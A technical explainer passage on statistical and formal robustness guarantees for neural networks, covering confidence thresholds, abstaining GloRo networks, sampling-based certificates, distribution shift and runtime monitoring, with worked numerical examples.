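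*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes lower and upper bounds on the probability of an acceptable response. Its verifier explores the tree of possible responses, starting with the most probable, and checks each complete response with a fixed rule. If it confirms acceptable responses with a total probability of 58% and violations with a total probability of 9%, the remaining 33% is unresolved, so the probability of an acceptable response lies between 58% and 91%.

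A prompt is "safe" if the bounds show that this probability is at least 90%, "risky" if they show that it is lower, and "open" if they show neither. This is a local tolerance of t = 10%, applied to the possible responses to one prompt instead of the perturbations of one input. Wadhwa and colleagues draw 300 prompts from a distribution that combines ordinary benchmark requests with adversarial system prompts. Because open prompts do not count as risky, a Clopper–Pearson interval on the number of risky prompts gives a lower limit for the risky share of the distribution.

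At 95% confidence, at least 42% of the prompts in a test of privacy leaks were risky for each of the five models. In a toxicity test, the lower limits on the risky share were 14% for Qwen3-4B and between 83% and 90% for three of the other models. A claim that a model is safe has to be based on the number of safe prompts, because citing a low limit such as Qwen3-4B's 14% would treat every open prompt as safe. Qwen3-4B had 142 safe, 54 risky and 104 open prompts in the toxicity test, so between about 42% and 86% of the distribution is safe at this tolerance.

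These shares refer to adversarial prompts that the researchers constructed, not to what ordinary users type. The method also needs the model's next-token probabilities, which companies often don't reveal. The experiments limited responses to 16 or 32 tokens, and longer responses are harder to verify because the number of possible continuations grows quickly with length.

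## Limiting the claim to confident predictions

An evaluator can also restrict a robustness claim to inputs that the network classifies with high confidence. Confidence usually means the softmax probability, which turns the scores z of all classes into numbers that sum to 1:

conf = e^(z of the predicted class) / sum of e^(z) over all classes.

The model-confidence threshold κ is the confidence an input must reach to fall under the claim. At the decision boundary, two classes tie for the highest score, so neither can have a confidence above 50%, and any κ above 50% excludes the boundary. Whether it also excludes the band of failing inputs along the boundary depends on how quickly confidence rises with distance from the boundary.

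Suppose the one-feature classifier's confidence is 50% at the boundary and rises by 5 points for every 0.1 of distance from it. At ε = 0.1, every input that isn't locally robust has a confidence below 55%. With a threshold of κ = 55%, the claim covers 80% of the population, and every covered input is locally robust. Without κ, the robust share is 80%. The classifier is the same in both cases, so calling it "100% robust" is misleading without adding that the claim excludes 20% of the inputs.

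Real networks rarely separate the two groups so neatly. In this invented example, an evaluator has checked 1,000 random inputs:

| κ | Inputs covered | Certificates among them | Certified share of covered inputs | Covered and certified, of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1,000 | 700 | 70% | 70% |
| 70% | 800 | 660 | 82.5% | 66% |
| 90% | 500 | 470 | 94% | 47% |
| 99% | 100 | 99 | 99% | 9.9% |

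If the required share is 90%, the network fails at κ = 70% and passes at κ = 90%, where the claim covers half the inputs. Which figure matters depends on what the system does with the other half. If it sends them to a person, the relevant figure is 94%, the certified share of the inputs it decides automatically. If it acts on every prediction, the relevant figure is 70% of all inputs, because only 230 of the 500 low-confidence inputs have a certificate.

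The same κ can also mean different things for two networks. Multiplying all of a network's scores by 10 raises its confidence without changing its predicted classes or critical radii. For example, scores of 2 and 1 give a confidence of 73%, while scores of 20 and 10 give 99.995%. The covered proportion is therefore a better basis than κ for comparing networks.

### Networks that abstain near the boundary

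In *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, Leino, Wang and Fredrikson build the exclusion into the network. Their GloRo networks have an additional class that means "no answer". To compute its score, they need a number Kᵢ for each class i, called a Lipschitz bound, which limits how much the score zᵢ can change per unit of distance in the input. If j is the class with the highest ordinary score, the score for "no answer" is the largest value, over all other classes i, of

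zᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ) × ε.

Within a distance of ε, zᵢ can rise by at most Kᵢε and zⱼ can fall by at most Kⱼε. If zⱼ exceeds the "no answer" score, no other class can overtake j, so the original network is locally robust at this input. For example, if two classes have scores of 5 and 3 and a Lipschitz bound of 2 each, the "no answer" score at ε = 0.3 is 3 + (2 + 2) × 0.3 = 4.2. This is below 5, so the network answers. At ε = 0.6, the "no answer" score is 5.4, which is above 5, so the network abstains.

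The margin an answer needs follows from ε here, so nobody has to choose κ. The construction also guarantees that two inputs within 2ε of each other never get different answers. If they did, their midpoint, which lies within ε of both, would have to belong to both classes.

A network that always abstains also meets this guarantee, so Leino and colleagues report the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and certifies. This share is 58.4% for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. Without the option to abstain, the network classifies 77.0% correctly, so abstaining loses a correct answer on 18.6% of the images. An attack failed to change the correct prediction on 69.2% of the images, so up to 10.8 of those 18.6 percentage points may come from robust images on which the network abstains unnecessarily.

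The Lipschitz bound is the product of the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a distance. It only has to be calculated once, after training, and certifying the entire CIFAR-10 test set then took 0.4 seconds, compared with more than ten hours for randomized smoothing. But the bound is only useful if training keeps it small. It was 15.8 for the GloRo network and above ten million for an ordinary network, which had a certified accuracy of zero.

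The CIFAR-10 network had six convolutional and two fully connected layers. Certification with Lipschitz bounds has since reached much larger models. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) train networks with 1 to 2 billion parameters for ImageNet, using layers that never increase the distance between inputs. Developers have to design or train a network for this kind of certificate, so it is of little help with an existing ordinary network.

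### Searching for a violating pair

Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, verify networks with ordinary training. For all pairs of inputs x and x′, they require

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and conf(f(x)) > κ ⟹ class(f(x′)) = class(f(x)).

Like Izza and Marques-Silva, they give Marabou two copies of the network and have it search for a pair of inputs that violates the rule. If a complete search finds none, the rule holds for every possible input. Repeating the search with different values of κ finds the lowest confidence at which the rule holds.

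Marabou can only handle functions made of straight segments, and softmax is curved. The method therefore approximates softmax with 35 segments and a maximum operation. This can understate the confidence by up to

(n − 2) / (√(n − 1) + 1)² + 0.01,

where n is the number of classes. With two classes the error is at most one percentage point, so a proof for approximate confidences above 74% covers all true confidences above 75%. With ten classes the error can reach 51 points, and the theorem is then of little use.

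The experiments used four datasets about people, such as loan applicants, and fully connected networks of up to 50 neurons. For German Credit, which classifies applicants as good or bad risks, the search found violations at confidences below 70% and proved robustness above 75%, even for large distances. The other three networks were robust at every confidence above 50%, and each proof took 50 seconds or less.

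A classifier can be nearly useless even when a proof of this kind succeeds. The German Credit network has an accuracy of 71%, and since 700 of the 1,000 applicants in the dataset are good risks, always answering "good" would be right 70% of the time. The threshold can also be too high to be practical. Athavale and colleagues ran a related fairness check on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, looking for similar defendants who differed in ethnicity and got different predictions. They still found such a pair with the threshold κ at 99%. At 99.9% they proved that none exists, but the proof took almost three hours.

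In 2026, Athavale and colleagues weakened the rule so that it applies only if the network's confidence in both predictions exceeds κ. Suppose the network approves one applicant with 95% confidence and rejects a nearly identical one with 55%. At κ = 90%, this violates the 2024 rule but not the newer one. The newer rule suits a system that sends low-confidence cases to a person, who would review the second application. This rule is the GloRo guarantee with "confidence below κ" in place of "no answer". Their newer tool, which handles the larger networks described at the beginning, accepts up to 561 input features.

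In *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen look directly for the smallest confidence at which a network is robust to a given perturbation. They define confidence as a margin, the score of the predicted class minus the highest other score. Their tool, VHAGaR, finds a lower bound on this threshold by using an attack to search for inputs with a large margin whose class can still change. It finds an upper bound by solving an optimization program to prove that no such input exists above some margin. The perturbations include rotation, brightness changes, a black square over part of the image, and ℓ∞ balls.

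VHAGaR handled image classifiers with 20 to 2,077 neurons. With a three-hour time limit, its lower and upper bounds differed on average by 1.9% of the largest margin the network can produce. Marabou's bounds differed by 154.7% on average, because many of its upper bounds were above that margin.

Even with an exact threshold, the proof may cover no real inputs. For a digit network with 100 neurons, the average threshold was 57% to 58% of the largest possible margin at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.05, and 80% to 81% at 0.1. The most confident image in the dataset had a margin of only 73% of the maximum. At the larger radius, the proof therefore typically covers artificial inputs but no digit from the dataset.

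The thresholds are so high because the proof must also cover inputs that are meaningless noise. When Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen looked for failures among 70,000 dataset samples at radius 0.1, they found none with a margin above 42%. They explain that restricting the proof to meaningful inputs would require a formal description of such inputs, which generally doesn't exist.

### One random sample for all thresholds

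Blohm and colleagues avoid this problem by making the claim about a population from which they can draw samples. They also let the evaluator choose both ε and κ after seeing the results. The procedure is:

1. Draw n random inputs and record two numbers for each, its critical radius and its confidence. Each input becomes a point in a plane.
2. For any ε and κ, call an input a counterexample if its critical radius is below ε and its confidence is at least κ. The counterexamples fill a region with one corner at (ε, κ).
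3. Make n large enough that, with high probability, every such region with a probability mass of at least η contains a sampled point.
4. Pick an ε and κ whose region contains no sampled point. The mass of that region must be below η.

The third step needs more inputs than the zero-failure formula gives, because there are infinitely many regions and the evaluator picks an empty one after the fact. The proof imagines a second sample of the same size. If the first sample misses a region with mass η or more, the second will most likely have at least nη/2 points in it. Now pool the 2n points and split them at random into two halves. The chance that k given points all land in the second half is at most 2⁻ᵏ. Two thresholds can pick out at most about (2n)² different groups from 2n points, so the chance of missing any region with mass η is at most about

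(2n)² × 2^(−nη/2).

Blohm and colleagues allow a total error probability α of 1% and assign half of it to this step. Setting the expression to 0.5% with η = 0.0001 gives n = 989,534.

#### From probability mass to a share of the covered inputs

A mass below η is not yet a useful guarantee. If κ is so high that no input reaches it, the region of counterexamples has no mass, however fragile the network is. The evaluator therefore also needs p_min, a lower limit on the proportion of the population with a confidence of at least κ. The definition of conditional probability then gives

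P(radius < ε | conf ≥ κ) = P(radius < ε and conf ≥ κ) / P(conf ≥ κ) < η / p_min.

With η = 0.0001 and p_min = 0.01, fewer than 1% of covered inputs can be non-robust. The bound is tighter when κ covers more of the population. If κ covers at least half, the bound is 0.0001/0.5 = 0.02%.

The other half of α is used to establish p_min from the same sample. To show that at least 1% of the population reaches κ, slightly more than 1% of the sample (about 13,100 of the 989,534 inputs) must reach it. For values of κ that fewer sampled inputs reach, the method supports no claim about the share of covered inputs that are robust.

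At each κ, the radius the evaluator can claim is the smallest critical radius among all sampled inputs with at least that confidence. Five points are far too few for a guarantee, but they show how this works:

| Confidence of the sampled input | Its critical radius | Radius to claim with κ at this confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 80% | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 90% | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
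| 99% | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The input with 90% confidence also lowers the radius for κ = 80%. The method allows no failures, so a single fragile input reduces the radius for every κ below its confidence, even in a sample of a million.

A deployed system can use this table to look up a radius for each new input from the network's confidence in its prediction. The chance that the input's critical radius is smaller than the one in the table is below η times the number of different radii in the last column. After training for robustness, the largest network in the experiments had between 26 and 60 different radii, so with η = 0.0001 the chance is below 0.6%.

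#### The cost of choosing thresholds afterwards

An evaluator who fixes one pair of ε and κ beforehand can use the zero-failure formula. For the same η and error probability it gives

n = ln(1/0.005) / 0.0001 ≈ 53,000,

about a nineteenth of 989,534. The additional inputs pay for the freedom to choose. The evaluator can publish the radius for every κ, and customers can pick different thresholds without weakening the statistical confidence.

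Fixing a grid of threshold pairs in advance gives most of this freedom with a smaller sample. Dividing the error probability among 1,000 pairs raises the required sample from 53,000 to about 122,000. If the sample contains no counterexample for a pair between grid points, the evaluator can round ε down and κ up to the nearest grid values and make the claim for that rounded pair.

Fixing κ also reduces the number of local checks, which matters more when the verifier is slow. An input with confidence below κ cannot be a counterexample, so it needs only one run of the network to determine its confidence. If 1% of the population has confidence of at least κ, only about 530 of the 53,000 inputs need a local check, and these can all use the same fixed radius. The full method has to find the critical radius of nearly a million inputs.

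### Results on 40 networks

Blohm and colleagues tested the method on four network designs, two for handwritten digits and two for CIFAR-10, with between 39,000 and 9.5 million parameters. They trained each design five times normally and five times for robustness. For the local check they used either PGD or auto_LiRPA, an incomplete verifier:

| | PGD | auto_LiRPA |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs sampled | 989,534 | 31,635 |
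| η | 0.0001 | 0.0025 |
| p_min | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Largest proportion of covered inputs that may fail | 1% | 5% |
| Largest network (parameters) | 9.5 million | 1.7 million |
| Runs consistent with the guarantee | 133 of 150 | 78 of 80 |

They tested consistency on 10,000 images not used in training or sampling, counting those whose critical radius was smaller than guaranteed. Of 230 runs, 211 were consistent. With an error probability of 1%, about two runs should have failed, but 19 did. Some of the difference may be noise in the test, because a κ that covers 1% of the population leaves only about 100 test images to count. The violations were also mild, with at most 1.7% of the covered images falling short of the guaranteed radius, compared with the allowed 1%.

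Blohm and colleagues point out that many of the failures came from particular splits of the data. Leaving out the two groups of 25 runs with the most failures gives 5 failures in 180 runs, or 2.8%, which they call close to 1%. But they picked out these groups based on the results, so the full count of 19 failures in 230 runs is fairer.

#### Radii measured by an attack

In the PGD runs, the recorded radius is the distance to the first counterexample the attack found, which is only an upper bound on the critical radius. A region that looks empty may therefore contain sampled inputs that are counterexamples. The test images can't reveal this error, because their radii were measured with the same attack.

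auto_LiRPA gives a lower bound instead, so its results support a claim about local robustness, but only for digit networks with up to 1.7 million parameters. For the network with 9.5 million parameters, the guarantee describes how far this particular attack had to go. One run on that network took about five hours on average after robust training, and the auto_LiRPA runs on the largest digit network took about four.

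#### Noisy copies of the same images

The theorem requires independent draws from the population, and no dataset of this kind has a million images. Blohm and colleagues therefore sampled from the 20% of training images that each network had not seen and added random noise with a standard deviation of 8/256 to every pixel. For CIFAR-10, 989,534 samples came from 10,000 images, or about 99 noisy copies of each.

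The guarantee holds for the population of noisy copies of these 10,000 images. Extending it to new images raises the problem of dependent inputs described earlier. If all copies of an image had the same radius and confidence, the sample would be equivalent to only 10,000 independent inputs. The same formula would then give η = 0.72% instead of 0.01%, and with p_min at 1%, up to 72% of covered inputs could fail. The auto_LiRPA runs are less affected, because their 31,635 samples come from 12,000 digits, which is fewer than three copies of each on average. Under the same assumption, the limit on their failure rate would be 12% instead of 5%.

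Noise changes the radius and confidence somewhat, so the true limits lie between these extremes. Blohm and colleagues acknowledge that their samples only approximate the real distribution, and they prove a version of the bound that allows for a known difference between the two. Experiments suggest that the measured radii carry over fairly well to unseen images from the same dataset, but this does not follow from the theorem.

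## When deployment inputs differ from the sample

A certificate covers one network and one input, so it stays true whatever other inputs arrive, as long as nobody changes the network. The share of inputs that are robust also depends on how often each kind of input occurs, so it can fall after deployment even though every certificate remains valid. If 97 of 100 daytime images have certificates and the system is then used at night, those certificates no longer support a claim about the images the system receives.

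### How far the robust share can fall

The total variation distance, Λ, measures how much two populations differ. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two populations assign to the same set of inputs:

Λ = max over all sets R of |P_sampled(R) − P_deployed(R)|.

Λ measures the difference between the population the sample was drawn from and the deployment population. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no inputs in common. The share of inputs in any given set differs between the two populations by at most Λ, so the robust share can fall by at most Λ in deployment.

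The robust share often falls by less than Λ. In the earlier example, the network was robust at 90% of day images and 60% of night images. Day images made up half of the evaluator's sample but only 30% of the second customer's inputs. If the distribution within each group is the same for both, Λ is 0.2 and the bound allows a fall from 75% to 55%, but the customer's true share is 69%. The share falls by the full Λ only if the network is robust at every input that becomes rarer and at none that becomes more common.

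An evaluator who knows Λ can add it to the required share of robust inputs. If Λ = 0.03, a claim of 95% in deployment needs a sample that supports 98%, which takes 149 inputs without a failure instead of 59. If Λ is 0.05 or more, no sample is large enough to support the 95% claim.

Claims about confident predictions can be far more sensitive. In the method of Blohm and colleagues, the proportion of covered inputs that may fail is η/p_min, where η limits the probability of a confident but non-robust input and p_min is the smallest proportion of inputs that the claim covers. A change in the population can raise the first probability by Λ and lower the second by Λ, so their bound becomes

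P(radius < ε | conf ≥ κ) < (η + Λ) / (p_min − Λ).

With η = 0.0001, it gives these limits on the failure rate:

| Λ | p_min = 0.01 | p_min = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.03% |
| 0.0001 | 2% | 0.05% |
| 0.001 | 12% | 0.28% |
| 0.005 | no guarantee | 1.3% |
| 0.05 | no guarantee | 14% |

The middle column uses the settings from their PGD experiments. At Λ = 0.005, the formula gives 102%, which rules out nothing. When a claim covers only 1% of inputs, a change affecting 0.5% of the population can replace half of the inputs it covers.

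The formula is slightly too pessimistic because its two worst cases cannot occur together. If the non-robust covered inputs gain probability Λ, the covered inputs as a whole can lose Λ only if the robust ones lose 2Λ, but no set can lose more than Λ. The corrected bound is (η + Λ)/p_min, which is 11% at Λ = 0.001 and 51% at Λ = 0.005. The second figure still allows about half of the confident predictions to fail, so the guarantee is of little use.

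### Why nobody can measure Λ for images or text

Two collections of 1,000 photographs from the same camera almost certainly have no photograph in common. Comparing how often each photograph occurs would therefore give Λ = 1, although the true value is 0. Long prompts to a language model have the same problem. According to *Efficient Distance Approximation for Structured High-Dimensional Distributions via Learning* (2020), the number of samples that general methods need to compare distributions grows exponentially with the number of features.

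A developer can train a classifier to tell sampled inputs from deployed ones, but this gives only a lower limit on Λ. *The matrix-vector complexity of Ax=b* (2026) restates the standard result that, when both sources are equally likely, no method can guess an input's source correctly more than ½(1 + Λ) of the time. A classifier that is right 60% of the time on new inputs therefore shows that Λ is at least 0.2. One that is right half the time doesn't show that Λ is small, because it may be a poor classifier. Small values are also hard to detect. At Λ = 0.001, even the best possible classifier is right only 50.05% of the time, and a test at the 5% significance level would need about 2.7 million inputs to have an even chance of distinguishing that from random guessing.

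Λ can be hard to compute even with a formula for both populations. Bhattacharyya, Gayen and Meel (2024), in *Total Variation Distance for Product Distributions is #P-Complete*, prove that computing it exactly is as hard as a class of counting problems for which no efficient algorithm is known, even when all features are independent and have only two values. *Total Variation Distance Estimation through Domain Reduction* (2026) gives an efficient way to approximate it for mixtures of distributions with independent features. Both results assume a formula for each population, which nobody has for real photographs or prompts.

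Robustness can change little even when Λ is large. Blohm and colleagues drew their samples by adding noise to images and tested the result on ordinary test images. For handwritten digits, the noise leaves specks on a black background, so the two populations are easy to tell apart and Λ must be close to 1. The bound is then uninformative, yet 122 of the 130 runs on digits were consistent with the guarantee. The noise changed nearly every image but apparently had much less effect on the radii and confidences. To find out how much those changed, an evaluator has to measure them on deployed inputs.

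### Measured changes in robustness

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OODRobustBench*, attacked 706 robustly trained networks on standard test images and on images of the same classes from other sources. For both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they used four alternative collections and 15 corruptions, such as blur, fog and noise, at five levels of severity. The attack radius for each network stayed the same throughout. Robust accuracy fell on average by 18 percentage points for CIFAR-10 networks at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, by 20 points for those at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, and by 27 points for ImageNet networks at 4/255. (The paper's headline figures of 18, 31 and 24 are averages that also include attacks not used in training.) On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, fog alone lowered robust accuracy by 30 points.

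Part of the fall is an ordinary loss of accuracy. This table gives averages for four of the CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255, on the standard images and then on the changed ones. The last column follows from the other two:

| Training method | Accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust, of correctly classified |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDM | 93.2% → 76.0% | 70.7% → 44.4% | 76% → 58% |
| HAT | 88.1% → 69.4% | 60.9% → 35.1% | 69% → 51% |
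| AWP | 88.2% → 69.8% | 60.1% → 38.2% | 68% → 55% |
| FBF | 83.3% → 64.9% | 43.3% → 25.3% | 52% → 39% |

HAT starts slightly ahead of AWP and ends three points behind, partly because it lost 46 points under Gaussian noise, while the average network lost 9. Li and colleagues observe that more robust networks lose more, and in this table BDM loses 26 points while FBF loses 18. But *ControlledShifts* (2026), a study of models that predict movement, points out that a weak model may lose little because it had little to lose. FBF lost a larger share of its robust accuracy than BDM did (42% versus 37%), and BDM is still far ahead. A developer choosing between networks should compare their robust accuracy after the change.

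For most of the changes, a linear function of networks' robust accuracy on the standard images explained over 90% of the variation in their robust accuracy on the new ones. The linear fit was poor for noise, fog and contrast, and the networks that departed from it were mostly the best ones, which are also the most likely to be deployed. On ImageNet, a ten-point gain on standard images brought a gain of only about one point on foggy ones.

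These figures come from attacks, so they are upper bounds on robust accuracy. Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2021) studied certificates in *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions*, measuring the average certified radius of smoothed classifiers on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Changes in fine detail, such as noise and JPEG compression, reduced the average radius relatively little, while changes that affect large areas, such as fog, frost and contrast, reduced it by up to 54%. Other networks trained for robustness still resisted attacks on these images, so the images were not simply too hard. The average does not show how the share of inputs certified at any particular radius changed.

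More recent work suggests that a single failure rate can miss changes in how a model fails. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) used adversarial patches to attack models that locate objects in images, then repeated the test on driving scenes from Waymo. The attacks succeeded more often than before against some models and less often against others. InternVL3-2B had failed mostly by missing the object. Its omission rate fell from 56.7% to 4.6%, but its overall failure rate fell much less. In most of the remaining failures, it reported the wrong place or the wrong object, errors that the rest of the system cannot detect. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025), which measures accuracy, warns that real datasets contain several changes at once that may go unnoticed. Large pretrained models did well on its controlled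 datasets but often had limited success on real ones.

The change can also arise inside the system. Some smoothed classifiers first remove the added noise with a diffusion model, a network trained to clean up noisy images. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) found that the diffusion model misestimates the noise and outputs images unlike those the classifier was trained on. Retraining the classifier on such images raised certified accuracy.

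### Reweighting the old sample

If deployed inputs are available but certifying them takes too long, an evaluator can reuse the old certificates and give each input a new weight. The weight is the density ratio w(x) = q(x)/p(x), where p is the probability density of input x in the sampled population and q its density in deployment. The estimated share is

(1/n) × Σ w(xᵢ) yᵢ,

where yᵢ is 1 if input i has a certificate and 0 otherwise. Weighting by known operating conditions, such as day and night, is a simple case.

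Reweighting usually assumes that the correct label for a given input stays the same, which *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) states as the definition of covariate shift. A claim about robust accuracy needs this assumption, but a claim about the robust share does not, because local robustness depends only on the input and the network.

Uneven weights make the sample less informative. The effective sample size is approximately

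(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

Suppose 10 of 1,000 sampled images show fog, but fog makes up half of the deployed images. Each foggy image then has a weight of 50 and each of the others about 0.5, so the effective sample size is about 40. If all 1,000 images have certificates, the zero-failure formula with n = 40 gives a lower limit of 92.8%. This is too high, because ten foggy images without a failure give a lower limit of only 74% for foggy images. The network could be robust at 74% of foggy images and at every image without fog, which would be 87% of deployed images. The effective sample size describes how much an average varies and does not by itself give a guarantee. If the old sample contains no fog, reweighting cannot correct for its absence.

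Weighting sampled inputs by every pixel is impractical. If 784 features are independent and normally distributed, and the mean of each shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation, about 2,500 weighted inputs provide only as much information as one input drawn from deployment. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) therefore computes weights from a small number of learned features. The estimate is biased if these features omit a relevant change, and less stable if they include irrelevant ones.

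Another option is to reduce the largest weights. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) discusses raising every weight to a power between 0 and 1, which reduces variance but corrects less of the shift. Capping the weights is safer for an "at least" claim. A cap can only lower the weighted share, provided the evaluator does not rescale the weights afterwards, whereas a power below 1 raises all weights that were below 1. But a cap can lower the estimate a lot. With a cap of 10 in the fog example, the estimate cannot exceed 60%, even if every image has a certificate.

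In practice, the evaluator also has to estimate the weights from samples of both populations. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) notes that a popular way to estimate them gives very different results across samples when the weights have no upper limit. A confidence interval that treats the estimated weights as exact leaves out this estimation error.

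### Sampling again after deployment

A new random sample of deployed inputs makes Λ and density ratios unnecessary. The sample also needs no labels if the claim is about the robust share, because the verifier compares the network's output with the network's own prediction. If the true share has fallen from 99% to 94%, checking 59 inputs and allowing no failures will detect the drop 97% of the time.

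To claim that a year's twelve monthly results all hold, the evaluator must divide α by twelve, as when setting separate limits for several groups. This raises the monthly sample for a 95% claim from 59 to 107 inputs.

Each check applies only to the period it covers. The share of locally robust inputs can be high for a month even if it was low on a few foggy days, just as it can be high overall but low for one group. Checking smaller samples more often reveals such periods sooner but supports weaker claims about each one.

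### Checking stability on live inputs

A system can also check each input as it arrives, again without labels. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes monitors that perturb the input and treat an unstable output as a warning. Their main limitation is that they run the network several times per input, which may be too slow for an autonomous system. Testing a few perturbations also provides much weaker evidence than a certificate, for the reasons given in the section on local tolerance.

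The monitor in *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* stores a network's past inputs and outputs. For each new input, it searches for earlier inputs within a fixed distance and raises an alarm if any of them received a dissimilar output. This requires no additional runs of the network and no access to its internals. But the monitor can find a violation only when two similar inputs arrive. This is likely with consecutive video frames but unlikely with unrelated photographs, so a long period without alarms on such photographs is little evidence of robustness.

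Neither kind of monitor detects stable errors, such as a network labeling every foggy image "empty road", so a developer still needs some labeled deployment inputs to check accuracy.

### Predicting certified radii from a calibration set

For smoothed classifiers, certifying live inputs normally takes thousands of noisy copies of each one. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026), in *RRISE*, replace these with a single run of a second network, which predicts the probability of the most frequent class under noise. Since the prediction may be too high, they calibrate it:

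1. Take a set of inputs that played no part in training the second network.
2. For each one, run the usual smoothing procedure to get a lower confidence bound on the probability of the class that the second network predicts.
3. Subtract this bound from the second network's predicted probability.
4. Choose an offset large enough to cover a set proportion of these differences.

At deployment, the system subtracts the offset from each prediction before calculating the radius. For example, with a predicted probability of 0.93, an offset of 0.05 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.25, the radius is 0.25 × Φ⁻¹(0.88) = 0.29.

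On CIFAR-10, the method correctly classified 70.3% of test images and certified them at some positive radius, compared with 70.9% for smoothing with 10,000 copies. Preparing the second network also takes computing time, which the method makes up after about 50,000 to 100,000 inputs, depending on the dataset.

The main experiments allow the probability bound to be too high for 25% of inputs. All of these could be among the certified ones, so a certified accuracy of 70.3% guarantees a true robust accuracy of only about 45%. Park and colleagues also test stricter limits, down to 1%.

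The guarantee requires new inputs to be exchangeable with the calibration inputs, as they would be if both were random draws from the same population. Ordinary smoothing does not need this, because it draws fresh noise for each input and its error probability applies to each input separately. Here the 25% is an average over inputs, and the errors may be concentrated in one group. If 20% of the calibration images were taken at night, the radius for every night image could be too large and the guarantee would still hold. For a customer with 70% night images, 70% of the radii would be too large. In general, a change in the population can raise the 25% by as much as Λ.

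Park and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest monitoring the deployed inputs or recalibrating when they change. Recalibration needs no labels, but it requires running the full smoothing procedure on a new set of deployed inputs. Until that is finished, the system keeps issuing radii based on the old offset.
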